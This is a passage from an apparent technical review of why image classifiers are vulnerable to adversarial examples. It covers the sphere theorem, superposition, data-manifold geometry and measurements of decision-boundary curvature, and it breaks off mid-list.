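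Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with a small error rate on this sphere must have errors close to the other points on average, whatever the shape of its boundary. They start from a known result in geometry that, for a given share of the sphere, the error set furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. A more complicated boundary therefore can't increase that average distance.

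The remaining step is to work out how far away a cap can be. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction one calls "up". A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere starts at a height of α/√n, where α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The average distance to an error is thus at most about

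α / √n.

An error rate of 1% gives α = 2.33, and therefore a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions or 0.04 in 3,072. Doubling either distance requires fewer than two errors in a million. Three very different networks, the largest with 29 million weights, came close to this limit on distance during training.

One of the three networks could produce only ellipsoids, which are about as smooth as a boundary can be. Such a boundary is perfect if the half-length of each of its 500 axes lies between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, 325 axes had the wrong length, yet the estimated error rate was only 10⁻²⁰, because a typical point has a component along every axis and the mistakes cancel. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with a perfect ellipsoid. Training reduced the average loss but introduced errors within 1,000 steps. When the same network started normally and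 trained on unlimited fresh data, it found a perfect boundary, so the fragility is not inevitable even for this network.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related argument that attacks changing only a few of the input's numbers should be expected whenever a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of regions. If this is right, limited complexity does not protect a classifier.

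### What natural images may lack

Points on the spheres are spread evenly in every direction, and the spheres' codimension is only one, whereas photographs seem to have a codimension in the thousands. The formula depends on the dimension of the data. On a 20-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about half the radius. For data of such low dimension, the theorem would hardly explain invisible perturbations.

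Most of the variance in images of handwritten digits lies in about 100 directions, so a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variance can isolate 1% of the digits while staying far from the rest. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a boundary, and the average distance from a digit to the isolated region was 6.59. An ordinary network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the data and the error rate therefore leave much of that network's fragility unexplained. A network with adversarial training had a higher error rate, 1.4%, yet its average distance was about 5.0.

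Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise find that real image classes are much more localised than theories of this kind usually assume. They also find that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, across many datasets and network designs. That trend fits the sphere theorem, but also the linear account and the result for random networks. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes it.

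### Useful features that a network ignores

A preference for simple functions can make a boundary fragile by leading the network to ignore part of the evidence. In the two-coordinate experiment from *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, networks relied on the coordinate that could separate the classes with a single cut, even when it gave the smaller margin. An attacker can fool such a network with a small change to that coordinate, while the other coordinate still clearly indicates the right class.

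Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier for the two spheres can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still reach an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. The classifier adds up the squares of the remaining coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. But those coordinates account for only 38% of a typical point's squared length, so the gap it measures between the classes is only √0.38 times the full gap. A typical point is then about 0.09 from the boundary, compared with 0.15 for a perfect sphere midway between the classes, and this difference would not show up in test accuracy.

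### Superposition

The accounts so far concern the input space, but a more recent one concerns how networks store information internally. In this account, a feature is anything a layer represents, such as fur or a wheel, and corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's neuron outputs. A layer with 90 neurons has only 90 perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

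An attacker can activate many features together. Let each direction have length 1, let feature i have strength aᵢ, and let oᵢ be its overlap with the "cat" direction. A network that reads the cat feature by projecting onto its direction obtains

a_cat + o₁a₁ + o₂a₂ + …

Suppose 900 other features each have an overlap of +0.1 or −0.1. Changing one of them by 0.01 shifts the cat reading by 0.001. Changing all 900 by 0.01, with signs chosen so that the shifts add up, shifts it by 0.9. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with overlaps in place of weights.

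*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features, and found that their vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this with 100 features and 20 neurons. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron. The resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so superposition did not fully explain their robustness.

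Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in an ImageNet network or measure it directly, so they trained a second network to break each layer's activity down into features. This worked better on robust networks, as expected if they have less superposition. In the last group of layers, attacked pictures activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean ones. This fits the superposition account, but it would also fit other theories in which an attack disturbs many features.

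*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of fragility with flat boundaries. Its simplest networks have two linear layers, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The middle layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the representations of different classes overlap. The researchers calculated the best attack from these overlaps, and the attacks that projected gradient descent (PGD) found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

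The effect is weaker in image networks of normal width. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They compared each attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy.

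Weight decay is a standard penalty on large weights. In networks without the narrow layer, increasing it reduced the representation from about 29 effective dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. So the kind of penalty that reduced tilting in Tanay and Griffin's work may increase interference inside a deep network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

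### Noise-like perturbations and transfer

On the linear account, a perturbation copies the signs of the weights, so it looks like noise only if the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the weights of their classifier for 3s and 7s had no recognisable connection with the digits. Tanay and Griffin point out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, and that the perturbations needed to fool such classifiers are large enough to see. Tilting explains the noise better, because pictures vary least in their fine-grained patterns, and a boundary that leans in a direction of low variance is vulnerable to those patterns. In the experiments with 3s and 7s, the weights went from resembling a blurred digit to looking like noise as regularisation weakened.

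Superposition could also produce perturbations that look like noise, because an attack would combine many features unrelated to the picture. Gorton and Lewis propose this but do not test it separately. The sphere theorem doesn't predict what a perturbation would look like.

Transfer between networks is harder to explain. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit data in half and trained networks on each half. Perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, just large enough to fool a network trained on one half, fooled networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time. Perturbations enlarged to 0.1 fooled them between 22% and 50% of the time, compared with under 3% for random noise of that size.

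This pattern is easy to understand if the boundaries are flat. Suppose two flat boundaries are equally far from a picture and their directions differ by an angle φ. An attack aimed straight at one must be 1/cos φ times longer to cross the other too, so enlarging it from 0.06 to 0.1 is enough for angles up to about 53°. Neither random starting weights nor a tilt that depends on the particular mislabelled or unusual pictures in one training set can explain transfer, because either would give each network an unrelated direction. The sphere theorem guarantees that each network has errors nearby, but not that two networks share them.

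Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A network built from units that respond only near a particular point matched the deep network's wrong class 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

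Stevinson and colleagues varied the cause directly in their linear networks. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their overlaps differently, and attacks transferred between them only 5% of the time. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when a strong pattern of correlation in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement. For image networks, they report that overlaps between classes were similar across random starts, which is only indirect evidence about transfer.

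## Whether adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold, and why

The shortest attack should run along the data manifold if the decision boundary cuts through the manifold at a steep angle, and almost perpendicular to the manifold if the boundary lies nearly parallel to it. Shamir and colleagues tested these predictions on three image datasets.

### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into k numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from them. Every picture the second network can produce lies on a surface of dimension at most k. To find the directions along that surface near a picture, they compressed the picture, changed each of the k numbers slightly in turn, and recorded how the rebuilt picture changed. The k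 recorded changes span the on-manifold directions.

They then attacked the picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), projected the perturbation onto these directions, and computed

R = length of the perturbation / length of its on-manifold part.

R is 1 for a perturbation that stays on the manifold, and it grows without limit as the perturbation becomes perpendicular to it. They also applied the on-manifold part alone and measured how much of the attack's effect on the network's output remained. In a second experiment, they restricted the attack to moving either on or off the manifold and compared the distances required.

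| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per picture, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimension of the autoencoder's surface, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| R for adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| R for a random direction, √(n/k) | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| On-manifold share of the effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed, off-manifold steps only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
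| Distance needed, on-manifold steps only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold distance relative to a free attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Average distance from a picture to its rebuilt version | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.76 |

An attack confined to off-manifold directions needed a perturbation only 1% to 3% larger than an unrestricted attack did. An attack confined to the manifold needed one about four to six times as large, and on digits and CIFAR-10 it changed the image in ways a person could interpret. For example, it turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a circle at the top.

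### The comparison with a random direction

An R of 5.59 means that the CIFAR-10 perturbations make an angle of about 80° with the manifold. This is weak support for the data-following view, because most directions in 3,072 dimensions lead off any given 128-dimensional surface, and a random one makes an angle of about 78° with it. The ImageNet perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than chance, and those for the digits are clearly less so, at 74° against 82° for a random direction.

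The comparison is clearer after dividing by the number of directions. On the digits, the network's output is about twice as steep along a typical on-manifold direction as along a typical off-manifold one, and on ImageNet it is about 1.2 times as steep. CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three where the typical off-manifold direction is steeper, by about 15%. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the digits differ because even a linear classifier can classify them.

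The attack distances mostly repeat the evidence from the ratio R. Suppose the network is nearly linear over the length of an attack, and split its gradient g into an on-manifold part g_on and an off-manifold part. A free attack needs a distance of |f|/‖g‖, and an on-manifold attack needs |f|/‖g_on‖. The second distance divided by the first is ‖g‖/‖g_on‖, which is R. The measured distance ratios of 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70 are close to the measured R of 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have given ratios of 7, 4.9 and 6.5.

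By the same reasoning, if a perturbation runs along the gradient, its on-manifold part produces 1/R² of the change in output. The predicted shares are 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured 8%, 4% and 2%. A random gradient would give 2%, 4% and 2%.

These measurements count against vertical walls, which would give an R of 1 and make off-manifold attacks impossible. They don't show that training favours off-manifold directions, because a gradient pointing in a random direction would produce nearly the same table, with perturbations that are also small and nearly perpendicular to the manifold. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) similarly argue that off-manifold attacks are a natural consequence of the gap between the dimension of the data and the dimension of the input.

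### How well the autoencoder locates the manifold

Even the case against walls depends on the autoencoder's directions roughly matching those of the true manifold. If they were unrelated, projecting onto the autoencoder's directions would be like projecting onto a random surface, and R would be near √(n/k) for any network, including one with perfect walls.

The on-manifold directions are taken at the rebuilt picture, and they may differ a good deal from those at the original if the manifold curves noticeably between the two. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt picture is on average 7.88 away from the original, about a third of the typical distance between two random points in the cube. The off-manifold attack moves the picture by 0.305, so the directions come from a point about 26 times further from the original than the adversarial example is. This factor is about 255 on ImageNet and 2 on the digits.

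The paper's appendix also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10. If that is an average over pixel values, the typical distance would be only about 0.55, which is hard to reconcile with 7.88. A distance of 0.55 would still be nearly twice the length of the attack.

The on-manifold parts of the perturbations look meaningful. In one attack that changed the classifier's label from plane to ship, the on-manifold part tinted the grass blue, like the sea. The directions therefore correspond to recognisable changes in a picture. This is weaker evidence that they are the right directions for that particular picture, because an autoencoder trained on pictures would tend to produce recognisable changes anyway.

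The autoencoder also uses many more dimensions than the 13 to 26 that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues correctly note that too large a k makes R too small, but a smaller k would also raise the random ratio, to 12.4 at k = 20.

### Artificial pictures with a known manifold

An artificial dataset avoids the problem because its manifold is known exactly. For each example, Shamir and colleagues drew 128 hidden numbers between 0 and 1 at random and assigned the class by whether their average was below 0.5. A fixed formula then turned the hidden numbers into 3,072 pixel values. In the linear version, each pixel was a weighted sum of a few hidden numbers. Another version passed each sum through a sine wave whose number of cycles varied between pixels, and a third used a polynomial of degree up to 20 instead.

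They trained a fully connected network on each version and took a single attack step from 100 new pictures. They repeated this for three random starts. A random direction would give an R of about 4.9.

| Formula for the pixels | Test accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Trigonometric | 94% | 32.77 |
| Polynomial | 93% | 18.11 |

The two curved versions are the best evidence in the paper, because the ratio is far above chance and the manifold is known exactly. In the trigonometric version, a typical off-manifold direction is about seven times as steep as a typical on-manifold one. The perturbations were also far too short to reach pictures of the other class. They were about 0.5 long, while the two closest pictures in the set were more than 25 apart.

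In the linear version, the attack stayed almost entirely on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, because a flat boundary can separate the classes there without using the off-manifold directions. All three versions have a codimension of 2,944, so a large codimension alone isn't enough to turn the gradient off the manifold.

However, a high ratio can come from either a steep off-manifold slope or a gentle on-manifold one. The sine waves fold the surface, so a small change in the hidden numbers moves the picture a long way, and the class changes slowly with distance along the surface. A network that had learned the classes well would have a gentle on-manifold slope for that reason alone, and R would be large even if the off-manifold slope were ordinary. Reporting the two slopes separately would have shown how much each contributed.

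Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already used a known manifold closer to real pictures. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest unperturbed picture of the same letter in the same font. This was nearly always the original picture, so the perturbation led almost straight off the manifold.

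They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat surface through the 50 nearest neighbours of each picture. This result is also close to chance, because a random step from a 50-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions ends at a distance from the surface of about 97% of the step's length.

### Mistakes on the manifold

Adversarial examples can also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues constructed them by changing the latent variables that generate a picture instead of changing its pixels. For letters, they used the known transformations, and for real pictures, they used a separate trained generator for each class, which was meant to keep the true class the same. One example removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually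 changed the pixels more.

Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, which a large enough test set would reveal. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. Networks with higher test accuracy were also more robust to on-manifold adversarial examples, and training on such examples improved accuracy. When only the amount of training data varied, robustness to adversarial examples that weren't constrained to the manifold didn't depend on how well the network generalised.

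This difference is more informative than the angles, because chance doesn't explain it. Training on additional natural pictures corrects the network's errors on the manifold, but not its errors off the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) examines how much of a network's weakness comes from each kind of error.

### How far a class extends off the manifold

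Salvatore and colleagues approached the off-manifold space from the other end. They started from random noise and changed it step by step until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If m directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is m. The network's confident images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class.

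CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results. At CLIP's normal image size, the images it confidently matched to a string of gibberish filled as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space that every picture must lie close to every class. Their measurement shows that a network is confident about countless images that no person would recognise, but it is less useful for deciding between walls and a sheet. The cat region behind a vertical wall extends the full height of the cube, so it also has full dimension, even if the wall is far from every cat. The procedure may also inflate the count, because random noise fills all 3,072 dimensions before the search begins.

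### Inserting pixels that never change

If perturbations leave the manifold, projecting a picture back onto it should remove them. Shamir and colleagues think human vision does something like this, and that projection could be the best defence for networks if anyone could locate the manifold precisely enough. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, using off-manifold directions they had added themselves.

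One experiment spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 picture over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. At a spacing of 5, each original pixel gets 24 inserted neighbours, so the picture grows from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160 pixels. The inserted pixels have the same value in every training and test picture, so any perturbation that changes them leaves the data manifold. Resetting them to the constant after an attack removes the part of the perturbation that lies in the inserted pixels.

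| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| With inserted pixels | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With inserted pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |

The inserted pixels made the network more accurate on clean pictures. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the constant pixels breaking a symmetry among the weights, which makes training easier. They conclude that the network gains accuracy by developing steep slopes along the inserted directions and that those slopes cause almost all of its fragility.

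The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker didn't account for the reset. An attacker who did would change only the original pixels, and such attacks already reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.07%. Bai and colleagues say they aren't proposing a defence, but the same problem affects the geometric interpretation. The 88.11% accuracy shows that a perturbation designed for all the pixels works badly once 96% of them are reset, but not that the boundary is far away in the original directions. A simpler attack with half as many steps lowered accuracy further, to 60.02% after the reset, which would be strange if this accuracy measured robustness.

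The results at other spacings are more informative. The network's first layer slides a 7 × 7 pixel window across the picture, moving it at each step by a fixed number of pixels called the stride. The table gives the accuracy under PGD after the reset.

| Spacing | Stride 2 | Stride 3 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 40.44% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 81.57% | 0.00% | 79.24% |
| 4 | 12.67% | 73.57% | 0.01% |
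| 5 | 88.11% | 89.51% | 92.12% |

The reset fails completely when the stride is a multiple of the spacing. Bai and colleagues attribute the poor results at such settings to the network learning less clearly that the inserted pixels are constant. The set-up suggests a more specific explanation. At these settings the window always lands on the grid in the same position, so some of its weights only ever multiply inserted pixels. Those pixels are zero here, so the data never change these weights, and weight decay shrinks them almost to nothing over 200 passes. The output then hardly depends on the inserted pixels, so the attack has to work through the original pixels, and the reset doesn't undo it.

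At most other settings, every weight in the window sometimes multiplies an original pixel and sometimes an inserted one. Training makes these weights large because they are useful on original pixels, so the network responds just as strongly when an inserted pixel changes. On this explanation, the steep off-manifold slope is a side effect of applying the same weights at every position.

It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. The inserted directions are artificial, and each corresponds to a single pixel whose value is the same in every image. The off-manifold directions of real photographs combine many pixels, and photographs usually vary a little along them.

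### Three explanations for a steep off-manifold slope

The dimpling account holds that training builds a steep off-manifold slope, which lets the boundary fit the labels with only shallow bends. It predicts that the slope grows during training and is larger when the classes are harder to separate on the manifold. The results on artificial pictures fit the second prediction, since R was close to 1 when a flat boundary could separate the classes and far above chance on the curved surfaces. However, the folding of those surfaces could also produce this pattern.

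**The slope is left over from the random start.** When the data lie on a flat subspace, the off-manifold weights of the first layer keep their starting values, so Melamed and colleagues could limit the resulting slope from above as well as from below:

off-manifold slope ≤ β √( 2a(n − k) ),

where β is the typical size of a starting weight and a is again the fraction of active neurons. The standard choice is β = 1/√n. With half the neurons active, n = 3,072 and k = 20, the slope is then at most about 1, twice the lower limit. Starting weights about 78 times smaller would limit it to 0.018, and the boundary in those directions would be about as far away as the picture is long.

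Weight decay has the same effect as starting with smaller weights. If each training step multiplies the untouched weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty, after T steps they are (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times their initial size.

This makes it hard to extend the account to ordinary image networks, which usually train with weight decay. By a rough calculation, the settings in Bai and colleagues' experiment would shrink an untouched weight to less than a thousandth of its starting size, yet PGD still reduced the accuracy of their network for ordinary pictures to 0.07%. A convolutional network probably has few untouched weights anyway, because its first layer processes small patches, and patches of real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction.

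The linear version of the artificial pictures fits this account less well. Those pictures lie on a flat surface, so there should be a leftover slope, but an R of 1.0001 means that the off-manifold slope was only about 1.4% of the on-manifold one. This isn't a contradiction, because the on-manifold slope may have been very steep. The proof also requires the corrections to the weights to be combinations of training pictures. Shamir and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the correction to each weight separately, so the corrections no longer meet that requirement.

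**Training is too slow off the manifold.** *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that the network has learned too little from the off-manifold directions. It calls a direction off-manifold if the data vary little along it but it still helps to tell the classes apart. In the cube, the cats would lie on a sheet slightly above the dogs.

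Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Having a beak settles those cases. Let u be a score for wing length, from −1 to 10 for birds and from −10 to 1 for insects, and let v be 0.5 with a beak and −0.5 without. The most robust boundary is v = 0, which ignores the wings and is 0.5 away from every animal. A half-trained classifier might use

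f = u + 2.2v.

It also classifies every animal correctly. But for the bird with the shortest wings, f is only −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, and the boundary is 0.04 away.

Gradient descent is slow to correct this. Near the solution, each step reduces the error in a weight by a fraction roughly proportional to the step size times the variance of its feature. The step size can't be much larger than one divided by the largest variance, or the weight for wing length would overshoot. The weight for a feature whose spread is σ_off then needs about

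(σ_on / σ_off)²

times as many steps as the weight for a feature with spread σ_on. A feature that varies a thirtieth as much takes 900 times as long. The training loss gives little warning. If 1% of the animals overlap in wing length, the loss can quickly fall to about 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.007, with the beak hardly used.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues proved such rates for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks in an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024). They then trained convolutional networks on ordinary pictures for far longer than usual. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes, but accuracy under PGD kept rising for 1,000 passes. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction. With that optimiser,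 accuracy on digits reached about 80% when each pixel could change by 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues reported after normal training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with Adam gave about 60% at the usual limit of 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for adversarial training, which is a reason for caution. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and after thousands of training passes the loss and its gradient are so close to zero that rounding errors can send the attack in the wrong direction. A stronger test would use AutoAttack or an attack on the raw outputs. The improvement also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network. Many ordinary image networks use this step, so slow convergence can't be the full reason for their fragility.

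The bird example is also limited because only the animals near the overlap are easy to attack, and a bird with long wings is further from the half-trained boundary than from the best one. Real networks are fragile on nearly every picture. The account fits this only if most photographs lie in the overlap, where the high-variance features don't determine the class. Even on this account, full training can't make a network more robust than the low-variance features allow. If the sheets of cats and dogs are only 0.1 apart, a perfectly trained boundary between them is still only 0.05 from the nearest cats.

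### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about experiments that vary one part of training at a time.

| | Training builds the slope | Left over from the start | Slow convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold slope during training | Grows | Stays the same, or shrinks with weight decay | Approaches its best value slowly |
| Smaller starting weights | Little change | Boundary moves away | Little change |
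| Much longer training | Boundary stays close | No change without weight decay | Boundary moves away |
| Networks with different random starts | Similar slopes | Unrelated slopes | Similar slopes |

In experiments by Melamed and colleagues, smaller starting weights moved the boundary away from the data, but the data had been placed on a flat subspace. Attacks often transfer between networks, which is evidence against slope left over from the starting weights being the main cause for photographs. The evidence on longer training conflicts. Haldar and colleagues found that robustness to PGD rose steadily, whereas Mickisch and colleagues found that distances to the boundary, measured with DeepFool, peaked early and never returned to that level. The networks in the Mickisch study trained for much less time, so both results could be right.

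The direction of the gradient is another way to test the two accounts. In the bird example, the best boundary's gradient points entirely off the manifold, and R rises from 2.4 towards infinity as training completes. So on the slow-convergence account, a network can become more robust while its perturbations become more perpendicular to the manifold. The dimpling account ties robustness to a gentler off-manifold slope, so R should fall as a network becomes more robust.

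The letters that Stutz and colleagues generated would suit such a test, since their manifold is known and they resemble real pictures more than sine waves do. Recording the on-manifold and off-manifold slopes from the first training step, each relative to the size of the output, would show whether the off-manifold slope develops during training or is already present in the starting weights. Repeating the run with smaller starting weights, with and without weight decay, and with a second-order optimiser would then distinguish between the other predictions.

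## The measured shape of trained networks' boundaries

An attack shows where the boundary comes close to a picture, but not what the rest of the boundary looks like. Nobody can map the whole boundary for CIFAR-10, which has 3,071 dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each axis of the 3,072-dimensional picture space would need 100³⁰⁷² points. Researchers instead measure a few quantities at sampled points, such as the boundary's curvature, its area or the size of the region behind it.

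### Why drawings of the boundary mislead

A common picture shows a two-dimensional slice through the input space, with a colour for each predicted class. In a random slice, the boundary nearly always looks too far away. If a flat boundary is at distance d from a photograph, a random S-dimensional slice through the photograph meets it at a distance of roughly

d √(n/S).

For a plane in CIFAR-10's space the factor is 39, so a boundary 0.3 away appears about 12 away.

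In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the classes differed in only one direction. The median distance to the network's boundary was 2.5 in that direction, but 27.9 within a random three-dimensional slice. Godfrey (2023) reports a similar pattern in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* for attacks confined to S dimensions of an n-dimensional input space. When the Euclidean length of the perturbation is limited to ε, the attacks' success depends on ε√(S/n).

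A slice through several photographs can mislead in a different way, by making different boundaries look the same. In the cube example, such a slice is the horizontal sheet of data, and the walls and the nearly horizontal boundary cross it in the same curve. Projecting the whole space onto a plane can also mislead. *DeepView* (2019) warns that an unguided projection of a classifier loses a great deal of information. In an example from *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019), a five-dimensional boundary looks almost straight in projection, but slices show that it bends near the centre.

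Two-dimensional sketches of decision boundaries can mislead. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* draws a fragile network's regions as wrinkled and almost fractal, but notes that the real regions would look drastically different. A boundary drawn on paper has to be very long to pass close to most points, but in 3,072 dimensions a flat boundary can do so. A flat surface through the centre of the unit cube is typically only about 0.3 from a random point, while two random points are typically more than 22 apart.

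### Curvature near photographs

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, made an early measurement of curvature on two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they found the nearest boundary point and computed how sharply the boundary bends there in each direction v along its surface:

curvature = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖).

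F is the difference between the outputs for the two classes that meet at that point, and H is the matrix of F's second derivatives. Most of the 3,071 principal curvatures were close to zero, and only a few were clearly positive or negative.

The curved directions were largely the same from picture to picture. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training pictures and reduced them to 200 shared ones. The first of these look like small edge patterns at one place in the image. They then projected various changes to a picture onto the 200 directions and calculated what fraction of each change's length remained.

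| Change to the picture | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two pictures | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Image gradient, roughly a small shift of the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The flatness is consistent with both views. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) gives a recent version of the smooth-boundary view, in which the boundary has finite curvature and would ideally lie exactly between the classes. It argues that adversarial examples lie in a very small volume between the real boundary and the ideal one, because random noise would otherwise find them. That inference is doubtful, because random noise may hardly ever cross a flat boundary even when half of all space lies beyond it.

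The sheet with shallow dimples that the data-following view describes is also flat in most directions. The walls in the cube example can curve in at most k − 1 directions, and the sheet in at most k. With k = 20, either boundary would have at least 3,051 flat directions out of 3,071.

In both drawings, however, the curved directions run along the data manifold. Compared with random directions, the measured curved directions contain less of the difference between two photographs and about the same amount of a small shift. So neither drawing seems to describe the bending well. The comparison is rough, because a straight line between two unrelated photographs need not follow a curved manifold.

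*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts the dimpled manifold model among theories that depend on high curvature or sharp corners, which would make flatness evidence against it. But the striped example showed that the sheet is nearly flat when the off-manifold slope is steep enough.

The sign of the curvature may be more informative. Fawzi and colleagues found more negative curvature than positive near natural pictures. If F puts the picture's own class first, as their definition suggests, a negative value means the boundary bends around the picture. A dimple does this under every cat and over every dog. A wall that bends around a cat bends away from a dog directly opposite, so positive and negative curvature should roughly cancel unless cats and dogs are nearest to different parts of the wall. The excess of negative curvature therefore favours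 dimples, but only weakly, because the researchers did not report curvature separately by class or relative to the manifold.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) later found that the strongly curved directions also affect a network's ordinary answers. Networks use these directions as features of particular classes, while movement along flat directions hardly changes the output over a wide range. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) examined single perturbations that fool a network on many pictures. Locally flat boundaries could not fully explain how small these perturbations are, and curvature shared across pictures helped explain the rest.

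Fawzi and colleagues also looked for isolated pockets in the class regions of CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 pairs of images with the same predicted class, they searched for a path between the two images that never left the class. They always found one, even when one image was an adversarial example made from a picture of another class. This result is hard to reconcile with adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets, but it fits a sheet-like boundary with one large region on each side.

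### Boundary area from the volume of a thin tube

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko estimate the area of the boundary, meaning its (n−1)-dimensional volume. They use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. If a tube contains every point within ε of a smooth surface, and ε is small, then

volume of the tube ≈ 2ε × area of the surface.

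The volume of the tube, which contains all points within ε of the boundary, is easier to estimate than the boundary's area. Researchers draw random points from a region, run a one-step gradient attack of size ε from each, and count how often the predicted class changes. The share of successes estimates the share of the region inside the tube. With 100,000 points, the sampling error is small in any number of dimensions. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the result is a lower limit.

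They propose three regions:

- the whole cube of possible pictures;
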